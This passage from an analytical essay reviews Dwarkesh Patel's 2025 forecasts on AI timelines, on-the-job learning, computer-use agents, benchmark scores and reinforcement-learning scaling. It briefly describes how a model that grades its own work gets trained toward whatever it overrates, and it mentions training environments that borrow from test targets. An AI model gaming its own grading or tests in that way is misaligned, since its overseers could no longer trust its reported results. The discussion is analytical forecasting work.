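Other replies question Patel's conclusions from the trials rather than the trials themselves. Matt Reardon, whose reaction Mowshowitz quotes, accused Patel of assuming that work he was close to was harder to automate than average. Mowshowitz thought Patel's work probably is harder to automate than most, because Patel is an exceptional performer, but argued that most white-collar hours go to routine work that doesn't depend on somebody's subtle preferences. This is a serious problem for the 25% claim, since one podcaster's standards for an essay have little bearing on how an insurance company processes its claims.

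Greenblatt doubted that learning was the main obstacle in most jobs. In a comment on Patel's essay, he wrote that models couldn't match a human who had three hours to work in software engineering, usually because they were bad at acting independently or got confused. A person can learn little on the job in three hours, so an inability to learn can't explain much of that gap. He thought that inability might well be the main obstacle in the podcast tasks. He still came close to Patel's conclusion, since he was sceptical that AI would automate white-collar work on a massive scale without further progress.

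He also disagreed about how far models are from learning as people do. Greenblatt's best guess was that people at work mostly notice when something has gone well or badly, either because a colleague tells them or because they look at the result, and then adjust. Reinforcement learning can follow the same pattern, so he saw the difference as one of degree, in two abilities:

- **Self-verification.** A model needs to judge its own work in a way that holds up when it trains on those judgements. If it both picks clips and grades them, training will push it towards whatever it overrates, such as any sentence with a shocking claim in it.
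- **Sample efficiency.** An editor might get a feel for the audience after ten episodes. A model that needs the reaction to a thousand would wait years for them.

Bricken had told Patel in May that larger models learn from fewer demonstrations, which gave Patel a reason to expect better sample efficiency. Bricken compared a model of about 2 trillion parameters (weights) with a human brain of perhaps 30 to 300 trillion synapses, though he admitted that he didn't know how to convert between parameters and synapses. If Greenblatt and Bricken are right, developers might close the gap by improving methods they already have. That weakens Patel's argument that learning on the job is years away because he saw no obvious way to build it into current models. It doesn't change what he could get from the models in June 2025, because a model that needs a thousand corrections is of little use to a business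 that can offer ten.

Mowshowitz also thought Patel was comparing a cheap attempt to train a model with an expensive human education. An American doctor needs college, four years of medical school and several years of residency, and many other employees cost their employers more than they bring in for years. Few companies had put that kind of effort into teaching a model one job, which made sense to him while AI was improving so quickly. This matters for the 25% claim because in a stall, a company would no longer have to worry that next year's model would make its investment obsolete. Companies could also reorganise work around what models do well, without waiting for a model that fits a job designed for a person.

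Patel's argument made him pessimistic about the next few years but very optimistic about the decades after. Once models could learn on the job, he wrote, a single AI could in effect learn every job at once by pooling the experience of its copies. It might become a superintelligence quite quickly, even with no further improvement in algorithms. Greenblatt replied that this might take longer if learning from few examples needed a great deal of computing power. He put the computation in a human lifetime at about 3 × 10²³ FLOP and expected training runs of 10²⁷ FLOP soon, or more than 3,000 lifetimes' worth. He concluded that a model that learned as efficiently as the best humans, per unit of computation, would be vastly superhuman almost immediately. Kokotajlo, commenting on the same essay, agreed with most of it and disagreed mainly about how soon models would learn on the job.

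## June 2025: the forecasts for computer use and on-the-job learning

Near the end of his June 2025 essay, Patel said he would take a 50/50 bet on AI doing his company's taxes by 2028, and another on AI learning any white-collar job as well as a person can by 2032.

### The two bets

The tax bet is about computer use, meaning AI that operates ordinary software and websites through the screen, mouse and keyboard. Patel wanted an AI to do his small business's taxes from start to finish, as well as a competent general manager could in a week. It would have to collect receipts from different websites, find any missing ones, email people until they sent their invoices, fill out the form and send it to the IRS. He expected some very good demonstrations of computer use in 2026 and 2027, but they wouldn't settle the bet unless the AI could complete a week-long job.

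The learning bet requires an AI to learn on the job as easily and quickly as a person does, across all white-collar work. Patel's example was an AI video editor that, after six months, understood his preferences, the channel and the audience as well as a human editor would in that time. He set no condition on how the AI learned, so a system with frozen weights and excellent notes would count if it reached that level.

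Both dates are medians, and neither is a forecast of AGI. An AI that can file a tax return may still be unable to do most office jobs. The forecast for on-the-job learning is much closer to a forecast of AGI, since Patel thought an AI that could learn this way would bring about at least an intelligence explosion. He didn't say whether 2028 meant the start or the end of the year, but Daniel Kokotajlo and Zvi Mowshowitz both took it to mean the end. Patel called his probability distributions "super wide", and he thought misaligned superintelligence in 2028 was plausible enough to justify preparing for it.

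### Why Patel doubted fast progress in computer use

One problem, Patel pointed out, was that an agent might have to work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had done the job right. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt, so even if a developer runs thousands of attempts at once, the model can't learn from them until they finish. Two-hour attempts allow twelve rounds a day, compared with 720 for two-minute attempts. Patel added that images and video take more computation than text.

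When Patel raised the image problem in his May interview with Douglas and Bricken, Douglas said the extra tokens were "not that bad". Mowshowitz disputed the wait, arguing that a developer can split a tax return into small jobs and check each one, and that an agent that clicks and navigates menus very reliably would already have much of what it needs. Checking small jobs separately should work for finding a receipt, but less well for noticing that an afternoon email changes a decision made that morning, because that problem only comes up when an agent does the whole job.

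Patel's next doubt concerned data. Developers had no record of people using computers on the scale of the text they use for pretraining. He quoted a comparison from Mechanize, the automation company he had invested in, to training GPT-4 on the text data available in 1980. He could see ways around the shortage. Text might already teach a model a good deal about how interfaces work, reinforcement learning might need few examples, or models might build millions of practice interfaces for themselves. But he had seen no public evidence that models had become less hungry for data. (In 2026 he added another obstacle, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*: developers can't let a thousand agents practise on the same live website.)

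He also thought that simple ideas take a long time to get working, and again pointed to the two years between GPT-4 and o1. Computer use has less data and an unfamiliar kind of input, so he expected it to be harder than maths and coding. Mowshowitz replied that most of those two years went to finding the idea and committing to it, and that implementing it took about four months. But a forecast for computer use also has to include the time researchers spend finding the right idea. Mowshowitz's reply therefore depends on his other claim, that the remaining ideas are no harder to find than o1's and that companies now have far more resources, as well as reasoning models, to help find them.

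Douglas had a different explanation for the slow start. He told Patel that computer use is not fundamentally different from software engineering, only slightly harder to set up as a feedback loop. He said AI companies had put their people on coding because it was more valuable and more tractable, and researchers cared more about a model that could beat them at competition maths than one that could build a spreadsheet. If Douglas was right, computer use was behind partly because few people had worked on it, and it could catch up quickly once more people did.

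### From GPT-2 to a tax return

Patel based his 2028 date on the history of language models. He thought computer use was in its GPT-2 era and that doing a small business's taxes was the equivalent of GPT-4. OpenAI took four years to get from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Patel remembered GPT-3, which came in between, as very cool but not very practical, and he expected the same of computer use in 2026 and 2027.

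Even the end of 2028 is slightly less than four years after June 2025. Patel noted that computer-use agents had no pretraining corpus, got feedback less often and worked with unfamiliar actions. But the underlying models were already fairly smart, and the field had more computing power and more researchers than at the time of GPT-2. He thought these differences might offset each other.

The date this analogy gives depends on which year's language models the agents of 2025 are compared with. In May, Patel had asked Douglas why the agents shouldn't be compared with a 2007 language model trained on two trillion tokens, long before anyone had discovered the techniques behind GPT-4. Starting from 2007 would give sixteen years and a date of 2041. Patel offered no test for choosing between the two starting points, so 2028 mostly reflects his impression of how good the agents were.

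The 2032 date has a looser basis. GPT-1 had come out seven years before the essay, and Patel thought another seven years might be enough for someone to find a way for models to learn on the job, though he couldn't see one yet.

### "This decade or bust"

Patel used this phrase for the overall shape of his AGI timeline. The compute that developers used to train the largest models was growing more than fourfold a year. Over five years, that comes to:

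4⁵ = 1,024

Patel argued that growth at this rate can't continue beyond 2030, because developers will reach limits on chips, power and the share of GDP that can go to training. If growth fell to 1.5 times a year, another thousandfold increase would take about seventeen years instead of five.

The figures Patel gave Douglas and Bricken in May help explain the limit on chips. He estimated that the world's total AI compute was growing 2.25 to 2.5 times a year and suggested that chip production might hit a limit around 2028. If the largest training run grows fourfold a year while the total grows at that rate, the run's share of the total becomes 10 to 18 times larger in five years, assuming runs stay the same length. A developer who starts with 1% of the world's AI compute could sustain that growth for five years, but one who starts with 10% would need more than the world's total.

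After 2030, progress would have to come mostly from better algorithms, and Patel expected the easy improvements to run out there too. The chance of AGI arriving in any given year would then fall steeply. He called AGI timelines "very lognormal". This roughly matches his description, since a lognormal curve has a hump followed by a long tail, but such a curve doesn't drop suddenly in a particular year.

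This is how Patel could be sceptical about the next few years and alarmed about the decade. Suppose that, if AGI hasn't already arrived, its chance of arriving is 3% in each of 2026 and 2027, 14% a year from 2028 to 2030, and 4% a year after that:

| By the end of | Chance that AGI has arrived |
|---|---|
| 2027 | 6% |
| 2030 | 40% |
| 2032 | 45% |
| 2040 | 60% |

These yearly chances are an illustration, chosen to end at the 60% by 2040 that Patel gave in his book. He never published such a curve, and a gentler fall after 2030 would move some of the probability out of this decade. Still, anyone who believes in both 60% by 2040 and a steep fall after 2030 has to put a lot of probability on the next few years, more than a reader would guess from the 2040 figure alone. Patel said he was forecasting "a pretty wild world within a relatively short amount of time". But if AI turned out to be on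 the slow side of his two bets, he thought the world might look relatively normal into the 2030s or even the 2040s.

The argument depends on people still doing most of the research after 2030. If AI takes over the search for better algorithms, progress could speed up even as compute growth slows.

### Kokotajlo's reply

Kokotajlo expected this kind of speed-up, and sooner. In a comment under the essay, which Mowshowitz reprinted, he wrote that he and Patel didn't disagree by much. His median for an intelligence explosion was 2028, a year later than his median when he wrote *AI 2027*. He expected a superhuman coder, an AI that could take over an AI company's programming, in early 2028, and thought this roughly corresponded to Patel's tax agent. The coder might need to work independently for a month instead of a week, but at the rate AI was improving, he thought that would add less than a year.

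Kokotajlo saw only one serious disagreement with Patel, over on-the-job learning. Patel gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2032, and Kokotajlo gave it a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. Kokotajlo expected the superhuman coder to speed up the search for better algorithms, after which AI would take over the rest of AI research and speed it up further. A learning method that intuitively seemed likely to arrive in 2032 would therefore arrive later in the year the coder appeared. Patel had asked what researchers might discover in seven years, while Kokotajlo thought most of those seven years of research could happen in a few months.

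The two men expected similar first versions of continual learning. Kokotajlo pointed to *AI 2027*, in which developers train their models further every week, and eventually every day, using more and more data from real work. A better method replaces this "janky" one by the middle of 2027. Patel also expected a broken early version, because AI companies have an incentive to release new methods quickly.

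Their main disagreement is over whether AI can take over AI research before it can learn on the job. If Patel is right that people are useful mainly because they improve with practice, an AI without that ability might write excellent code but still be a poor researcher, because it wouldn't get better at choosing experiments after seeing fifty of them fail. In that case, automated research couldn't produce the ability to learn on the job, because automating research would already require it. Ryan Greenblatt, in a comment on the essay, agreed with Kokotajlo about the order of events but not the dates. He thought AI would probably automate AI research before it matched the best humans at learning from few examples, but his median for "things going crazy" was around 2032.

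Mowshowitz would have bet on earlier dates than Patel for both milestones. He also thought that if a tax agent arrived in 2028, the following two years would look "pretty weird", because an AI that could do that job could do many others.

### What Douglas and Bricken said about taxes

In the essay, Patel wrote that Douglas and Bricken expected reliable computer-use agents by the end of 2026. A user could say "Go do my taxes", and the agent would go through emails, orders and messages, chase invoices, ask about doubtful expenses and file the return.

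They had been more cautious in the interview. When Patel asked about May 2026, Douglas said an agent wouldn't be able to do taxes "with a high degree of trust". It could probably click through TurboTax, but might well miss something. He said agents would "absolutely" be able to fill out receipts and expense reports reliably by the end of 2026. He thought an agent could do the whole job by then, including deciding whether the champagne was a business expense, "if someone cares about it", meaning that a developer would have to do some reinforcement learning on the tax code.

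Patel had already objected that this wasn't a real prediction. Bricken thought it was, because the work wasn't very hard and someone only had to "connect all the pipes". But the condition makes the forecast hard to score, because if no agent can do taxes by the end of 2026, Douglas can say that nobody cared enough to train one. Douglas made firmer predictions about smaller jobs. He expected agents to book flights and apply three effects in a row in Photoshop by May 2026. He thought that by the end of the year they would ask the user when they were unsure of something, though he expected that to be tricky.

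### Computer use in late 2026

Agents have become very good at short tasks. The usual test is OSWorld-Verified, in which they operate real desktop software. Digitalic's *GPT-5.4 supera l'uomo nei task desktop* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 75% in March 2026, above a human score of 72.4%. By August, Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% and the top agent 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). These scores make Douglas's predictions about flights and Photoshop look reasonable. But the typical task takes a person about two minutes, and Epoch AI found that an agent can do about 15% of the tasks from the command line, without using the graphical interface, according to Digitalic.

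Patel's tax job is more like the tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a newer benchmark from XLANG Lab and collaborators. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one of them, the agent files a reimbursement claim through an old web portal. It has to read the company's guidelines, match receipts in an email account to charges at a bank, find employee details in a previous report, and respond to an email that arrives while it is working. If the evidence is inconsistent, it should ask the user before submitting.

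The benchmark has two scores, both based on checkpoints, of which each task has about 27 on average. *Partial credit* is the average share of checkpoints, by weight, that an agent passes. *Full completion*, the score in Epoch AI's chart, is the percentage of tasks in which it passes every checkpoint. The difference matters a great deal for taxes, because an agent that got everything right except the amount of a claim would earn most of the partial credit, but the claim would still be wrong. Small error rates also add up. An agent with a 97% chance of passing each of 27 independent checkpoints would fully complete only 44% of its tasks.

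The following scores come from the leaderboard compiled by Steel.dev, a software vendor:

| Model | Full completion | Partial credit | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | The benchmark's authors |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel AI, a co-author of the benchmark |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | Meta, its developer |
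| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, its developer, with modified tasks and grading |
| Gemini 4 Argon | none listed | 69.2% | Google, its developer, on the offline subset |
| GPT-6 Astra | none listed | 72.6% | OpenAI, its developer, on the offline subset |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. *RSIAgent* (2026) explains that the offline subset has 82 of the 108 tasks. Anthropic changed both the tasks and the grading for its Fable 5.1 test. Tabbit's reproduction of Anthropic's table gives full-completion scores of 36.1% and 39.6% for two other models. Some of Fable 5.1's apparent lead may therefore come from the modified test.

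OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, taking about 40 minutes per task, which is less than half the time a person typically takes. That score includes partial credit, so a business owner can't tell from it how many of the tasks Astra finished. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, and according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI put it 5.5 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 on a different benchmark, Agents' Last Exam. That comparison also used partial credit, so it doesn't show how many tasks the model finished either, and graphical software is the main tool in only about a third of the benchmark's public tasks.

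The failures fit Patel's worry about long tasks better than his worry about unfamiliar interfaces. *OSWorld 2.0* found that agents were mostly fine at clicking and coding, but they lost track of instructions, missed information that arrived while they were working, skipped the final check, and guessed when they should have asked the user. Douglas had expected agents to be able to ask the user when necessary by the end of the year. No model in the paper's comparison by task length finished any task that takes a person more than 163 minutes. But *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026), which graded more than 300 tasks one subgoal at a time, found that click errors were still among the main ways that agents fail.

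Specialised training hasn't solved the problem either. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports that Qwen-CUA-Max, a very large model built for computer use, finished 21.2% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks and earned 53.3% partial credit, about the same as Claude Opus 4.8, a general model. This doesn't directly test Douglas's claim that a month of one person's effort would be enough, because he meant training on taxes in particular.

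With weeks left in 2026, the forecast that Patel attributed to Douglas and Bricken looks wrong. An agent that fully completes fewer than half of its jobs, which typically take a person 1.6 hours, is very unlikely to file a business's taxes reliably. Full completion is a harsher standard than Patel's, because a competent general manager also makes mistakes. Even accountants at a prestigious firm once forgot to include Mowshowitz's city tax. But partial credit is far too lenient, and the agents still fail far too many jobs by the stricter standard.

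Patel's own bet is still open. A forty-hour week is 25 times as long as a 1.6-hour task, or between four and five doublings. To reach forty hours by the end of 2028, the length of job that agents can handle would have to double about every five and a half months. At the seven-month pace that METR reported in 2025, mostly for software tasks, it would reach forty hours in mid-2029. Both calculations are optimistic because they assume that agents can already handle the 1.6-hour tasks. But the best full-completion score rose by at least ten percentage points in the second half of 2026, and an even bet on 2028 still looks about right.

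## July to December 2025: doubts about reinforcement learning

Patel had argued in June from his own frustration as a user, but by December he was arguing from what AI companies did. On 2 December 2025 he published *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, calling himself "moderately bearish in the short term" and "explosively bullish in the long term". He aimed the essay at people who thought AGI was a few years away and were also excited about training language models with ever more reinforcement learning, two views he thought were hard to reconcile. Three guests had given him material for this argument during the autumn, though he had brought much of it to the interviews himself.

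### What the guests supplied

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and a winner of the 2024 Turing Award, thinks language models are a dead end. In the episode *Richard Sutton*, released on 26 September, he said an intelligent agent should learn throughout its life from what happens to it. Patel asked whether an occasional reward could teach a learner everything a new employee picks up, such as a client's preferences and how the company works. Sutton answered that the learner would also learn from everything it sensed. He added that the world is too big for anyone to teach a worker about their particular part of it in advance, an argument Patel later used.

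In the episode notes, Patel summarised Sutton's view that an agent able to learn on the fly would need no special training phase. This view already included half of the December argument. But Patel didn't accept all of Sutton's position, and kept asking why developers couldn't start from a language model and add learning from experience.

Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, criticised reinforcement learning itself in *Andrej Karpathy*, released on 17 October. He described a model that tries a maths problem a hundred times and gets it right three times. Training reinforces every step of the three successful attempts, including any wrong turns, because it scores only the final answer. Karpathy called this "sucking supervision through a straw". At a 3% success rate, learning whether an attempt succeeded provides about 0.2 bits of information on average, though the attempt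 may be thousands of words long.

Patel did his own calculation, comparing how much a model stores per token in training and within a session. The version of Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion weights was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 0.07 bits of storage in its weights per token. In the context window, the model uses about 320 kilobytes of working memory per token, 35 million times as much. Patel wondered whether this was why models seem so much more intelligent when they learn in context. His arithmetic is right, but working memory is uncompressed, so it holds far less new knowledge than its size suggests.

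Patel also pointed out that coding dominated AI companies' revenue from selling access to their models, which seemed odd for a technology that people called general. Karpathy replied that code is text, and that programmers already had tools for displaying and checking changes to it, while nothing comparable existed for slides. Patel wasn't sure this explained the gap, because his transcripts and clips were text as well. He now said that he had put good examples into the context, one of the remedies his critics had suggested in June, and conceded that he perhaps should have tried fine-tuning. His friend Andy Matuschak had told him about trying examples, fine-tuning and retrieval to get models to write good flashcard prompts, all without satisfactory results. This account is second-hand, but it is better evidence than Patel's own trials because Matuschak had tried fine-tuning and Patel had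 not.

Karpathy thought agents that could work like an employee or intern would take about a decade, an estimate he based on roughly 15 years of watching predictions in the field. Patel told him he had no prior on whether continual learning should take 5, 10 or 50 years. Four months earlier, Patel had put even odds on AI learning as well as a person by 2032, so he was evidently quite unsure of that date.

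Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, said a decade seemed "like an eternity". He objected that Karpathy expected the next ten years to bring as much change as the last ten, even though AI was already speeding up AI research. He also doubted that continual learning was a distinct problem. He thought sample efficiency was the important gap, and that developers had put remarkably little effort into imitating continual learning with long contexts and better memory.

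Patel took the essay's first heading, "What are we scaling?", from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. In *Ilya Sutskever*, released a week before the essay, Sutskever said that AI companies had whole teams producing new environments for reinforcement learning. He suspected that they inadvertently took inspiration from the tests they wanted their next model to do well on. He compared the models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, but has a worse career than a student who practises for 100 hours and also does really well. He thought models generalised far worse than people.

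Patel opened that discussion by saying that models seemed smarter than their economic impact implied, and Sutskever agreed. Patel also pointed out that reinforcement learning lacked the clean relationship between compute and results that researchers had found for pretraining. Afterwards, Patel posted Sutskever's remark, reproduced in Kellogg's *Bluesky Thread* (2025), that a human being is not an AGI because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning instead.

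### Why train skills that a learner could pick up?

The essay begins with the industry that was building practice environments, where AI models learned to navigate a web browser or build financial models in Excel. Patel reasoned that either models would soon learn such skills for themselves at work, making this training pointless, or they wouldn't, meaning AGI wasn't close. He noted that people don't have to rehearse every program they might use. He quoted the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who compared this training to expert systems, an older kind of AI that programmers built by writing down specialists' reasoning. Millidge said the effort companies had to put into expert examples had moved him slightly towards longer timelines.

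Patel anticipated the best reply, which is that teaching a common skill once may be cheaper than having each agent learn it on the job. If an agent can learn Excel on the job with $50 of computing, a million customers would spend $50 million in total. A developer could instead spend $5 million on a training environment and save most of that money. Patel accepted this for common tools such as browsers and terminals, but answered that most jobs also depend on company-specific skills, which AIs had no robust way to pick up.

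He was probably right about the jobs, but the concession weakens his inference. If a developer would teach Excel in advance whether or not on-the-job learning was close, then teaching it is little evidence of when the developer expects such learning to arrive. Even a developer that expects a human-like learner in 2028 still wants to sell a model in 2026 that can use Excel.

Patel's dilemma doesn't allow for the possibility that training in separate skills might gradually teach a model how to learn. He had suggested this idea to Karpathy, reasoning that in-context learning emerged from pretraining without anyone designing it, so learning over longer periods might emerge if developers rewarded a model for using what it had found out in earlier sessions. Karpathy wasn't persuaded. He thought people distil the day's experience into long-term memory during sleep, and that language models had no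 equivalent. One could test the idea by checking whether models trained in more environments pick up unfamiliar tasks faster with their weights frozen, but Patel cited no such test.

Patel thought robotics showed the problem most vividly. With very little training, a person can operate today's robots by remote control and do useful work, so the hardware must be good enough. The robots lack an algorithm that learns as people do, and developers therefore have to collect data in a thousand homes to teach a robot to fold laundry. This is a good argument that hardware isn't the main obstacle, but a weaker argument that data isn't, because the person at the controls has spent decades moving a body around and evolution may have provided a lot before that. Karpathy's example was a zebra, which runs after its mother minutes after it is born. A human operator needs very little additional training,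 which is different from learning quickly from scratch. Robots also matter less to Patel's forecast than the example suggests, since he defined AGI as the automation of knowledge work.

### The macrophage on the slide

The essay's best example comes from a dinner Patel attended with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist, who had long timelines, was asked what AI would struggle with. She said she had recently been looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and they could easily train a model for it.

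Patel thought this missed the point. The trained model would recognise macrophages on slides prepared in this lab's particular way, but the biologist would soon move on to another small task that needed its own model. He had said of his editors in June that people are valuable because nobody has to build a "schleppy" (tedious) training process for every part of their job. This is Sutton's point about the size of the world, applied to one person's work.

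How much the example proves depends on who builds the classifier. The lab won't pay an engineer $10,000 to automate something that takes the biologist 20 hours a year, but it probably would use an AI agent that could collect the labelled images, train the classifier and test it for $50. The biologist would still have to notice which tasks were worth handing over and correct the first batch of labels, roughly as she would with a new assistant.

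Patel's podcast provides a small example of the expensive approach, which is to create custom data for a single task. In a sponsor's message accompanying the Sutskever interview, Patel said that Labelbox, a training-data company, had helped him build a tool that rewrites transcripts to read like essays by helping him generate "the exact data" he needed. This was an advertisement, and he didn't say how good the results were. But rewriting transcripts was one of the three tasks from his June essay, and his account suggests that custom data helped with it, as Ryan Greenblatt had predicted. The data presumably didn't help with the other two tasks, which fits Patel's side of the argument.

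Patel went further and wrote that developers couldn't automate "even a single job" by building in a predefined set of skills. Call-centre work, which Karpathy had named, comes close to being an exception. Workers handle a series of similar calls, each lasting perhaps ten minutes and ending in a few changes to a database. Karpathy expected AI to take about 80% of the calls, with people handling the rest and supervising the AI. Patel's claim still holds because nobody has automated the whole job, but most of the workers might lose their jobs.

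### A researcher that can't learn

People who expected AGI within five years replied to Patel that the clumsy training only had to produce an AI that could do AI research. They said millions of copies of it could then work out how to make models learn from experience.

Patel found this "super implausible" because the automated researcher would have to discover the algorithm for AGI, which people had been trying to find for most of a century, while lacking the basic learning abilities that children have. He compared the plan to the joke about a business that loses money on every sale but hopes to make it up in volume, implying that a million copies of a researcher that can't learn wouldn't solve the problem.

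As it stands, this doesn't follow. Engineers regularly build things with abilities they lack themselves. People who can't fly design aircraft, and average chess players have written programs that beat grandmasters. Patel needs a further premise, that doing good research requires learning from experience. He could have found some support for it in Karpathy's work on nanochat, a ChatGPT clone of about 8,000 lines that Karpathy had just written. Coding models kept trying to insert a standard routine for coordinating eight processors, although Karpathy had deliberately written his own. Patel connected this to forecasts of an AI-driven explosion in AI research, and Karpathy said it was part of why his timelines were longer. But this was one programmer's experience with the models of October 2025, and the models were failing to adapt within a session, which developers could improve without solving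 continual learning.

A long comment under the essay gives three replies to Patel, and they resemble what Daniel Kokotajlo had written in June:

- Agents only have to speed up ordinary AI research. If continual learning is 5 to 15 years away at the current pace, agents that do nearly all the coding and are fairly good at analysing experiments might reduce that to 1 to 3 years.
- In-context learning might be enough. After training in enough different environments, an agent could arrive in an unfamiliar situation, take notes and work things out as it went.
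- A large group of agents could learn even if each one couldn't. The group might notice that customers needed some skill, build environments for practising it, and train the next version.

On the last of these, if models need 1,000 times as much data as a person to learn a job, 10,000 copies collecting data at once would gather enough in a tenth of the time a person would take. The commenter admitted that this wouldn't work for learning to win a war, because nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand wars. Patel expected diminishing returns from experience, because the millionth AI consultant is unlikely to see much that the other 999,999 missed. For the same reason, 10,000 copies doing similar work may gather much less than 10,000 times one worker's useful experience.

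I think the reply about speed is the hardest for Patel to answer, because it doesn't require the agents to learn as children do. Human researchers can keep supplying the judgement while the agents do the rest. The time saved depends on how much of the work the agents can take over. To cut ten years of research to two, they would have to eliminate 80% of the time. If writing code takes 60% of the time and agents make it instantaneous, the ten years become four, which the researchers spend waiting for experiments to run or deciding which ones to try. Patel's essay doesn't discuss this kind of partial automation, though he had come to accept the automated-researcher route by November 2026.

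Patel also inferred that companies expected their models to go on generalising poorly, because they were teaching them how consultants make PowerPoint slides, which a model doesn't need to know to automate a researcher like Ilya Sutskever. But a company that wants to automate research has to pay for it in the meantime, and it can do so by selling slide-making software to consultants.

### Slow adoption as an excuse

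Patel argued that most firms had got little from AI outside coding by the end of 2025 because the models weren't good enough. He called the common explanation, that companies take a long time to adopt any new technology, "cope". He quoted Steven Byrnes, who pointed out that skilled immigrants join the economy immediately and that AGI could do whatever they do. Patel thought AGI would have an even easier time, because it could read a firm's entire message history in minutes and immediately take on the skills that the firm's other AIs had learned. Hiring it would also be less risky, since employers can't fully assess a person before hiring them but could copy an AI that had already worked well.

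This argument is persuasive about AGI but applies less well to the models of 2025, because a tool that can do parts of a job spreads differently from a worker who can do all of it. Somebody has to reorganise the work around the tool, decide which files it may open and check what it produces. Karpathy's comparison of code with slides suggests that a model of the same ability can be worth much more where people have already built the right software. The example of immigrants is also imperfect, since even a very good foreign doctor can wait years for a licence. Still, Patel's work on transcripts and Matuschak's on flashcards needed no new software or licence, and the models disappointed both men. Missing capability and slow adoption were probably both holding AI back, and Patel was wrong only to treat slow adoption as an excuse.

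### Ten thousand times too little revenue?

Patel cited AI companies' revenue as evidence that their models were nowhere near as capable as knowledge workers. Those workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, he wrote, and employers would spend trillions on AI if it could replace them. He said the companies' revenue was "4 orders of magnitude off", meaning 10,000 times too small.

The wage figure is about right, at least at the low end. Karpathy guessed that knowledge work makes up 10% to 20% of the economy. World output is roughly $110 trillion a year, so that comes to $11–22 trillion. Mowshowitz thought Karpathy's share was too low and cited a McKinsey estimate that 31% of American workers did knowledge work in 2010.

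The revenue doesn't fit. OpenAI's finance chief put its annualised revenue for 2025 at over $20 billion, according to Sherwood News's *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). Multiplying that by 10,000 gives:

$20 billion × 10,000 = $200 trillion

That is nearly twice the world's output. With wages of $20 trillion, the ratio is about 1,000, or three orders of magnitude, and adding the revenue of OpenAI's competitors would reduce it further. Patel might have been counting only sales that replace office work outside coding, but he didn't say so. His conclusion doesn't depend on the larger ratio, because a factor of 1,000 is still a very large gap.

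A bigger difficulty is that revenue depends on price as well as capability. If AI did half of all knowledge work and competition pushed its price down to 5% of the wages it replaced, the $20 trillion example would produce only $500 billion of revenue. That figure alone would badly understate the change. Revenue can also overstate it, since many people who pay for chatbots aren't replacing anyone's labour.

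Patel expected AI models to start earning "100s of billions" by 2030, without having automated all knowledge work. Revenue has grown faster than that suggests. Anthropic's annualised revenue was above $65 billion at the end of July 2026, according to a source (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, Reuters, August 2026). OpenAI's was close to $70 billion, according to unnamed sources (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, Axios, September 2026), though another report had put it at a little over $40 billion only the month before. Both figures are unaudited, and both project recent sales over a whole year. If they are roughly right, the companies' combined rate was about $135 billion, and another 50% growth would take it past $200 billion, probably well before 2030.

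This counts against the essay's claim that models keep getting "more useful at the rate the long timelines people predict", but not against his claim that AI companies could earn that much and still be short of AGI.

### When may a sceptic move the goalposts?

Patel admitted that he had changed his mind about what AGI required. He said that if he had seen Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. As he had on Bankless that summer, he argued that researchers kept overcoming what had looked like the last obstacle without reaching AGI. He expected this to happen again by 2030, with good progress on continual learning but some "X, Y, and Z thing" still missing.

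In the essay, Patel also gave this defence a clearer test by defining AGI as the complete automation of 95% of knowledge-work jobs, which others could check. Without such a test, a sceptic can always find another missing ability, so that no achievement ever counts. Patel could still cite a new missing ability to explain why AI had not reached 95%, but he couldn't deny that AI which had reached it was AGI.

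Patel concluded more from this pattern than it supports. He had been wrong several times about which ability would be enough, so he should have doubted both that continual learning was the last one needed and that it was needed at all. He might have picked the wrong bottleneck again, and AI could automate a lot of office work by a route he hadn't considered.

### Ord's estimate of a millionfold increase

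Patel's last argument against quick progress was about returns to compute. In pretraining, researchers had found that a model's prediction errors fell smoothly as compute increased over many orders of magnitude. He accused people of using the prestige of that finding to justify optimism about RLVR, for which there was no good public trend. His main evidence was an estimate by a friend, Toby Ord of Oxford University, that a gain as large as the step from one GPT generation to the next would take about a million times more reinforcement-learning compute.

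Ord got there in three steps:

1. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the one before.
2. Two earlier estimates suggested that a developer could get the same gain from about 1,000 times more *inference* compute, which is the compute a model uses while it is answering.
3. OpenAI's results for its reasoning models o1 and o3 suggested that reinforcement learning needs about twice as many orders of magnitude as inference does.

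A factor of 1,000 is three orders of magnitude, and doubling that to six gives a factor of 1,000,000. Ord made the same comparison with smaller numbers in his preprint, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, where he wrote that matching a 100-fold increase in inference takes 10,000 times more reinforcement-learning compute.

At the fourfold annual growth that Patel had used in June, a millionfold increase would take ten years, and Patel didn't think such growth could last beyond 2030. Ord attributed the previous year's impressive gains to the very low level from which companies had started. A company that spends 0.1% as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining can increase it a thousandfold before the two are equal. Sutskever told Patel that, from what people were saying on Twitter, companies already spent more on reinforcement learning than on pretraining. If so, they could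 no longer multiply that spending without greatly increasing the total they spent on training.

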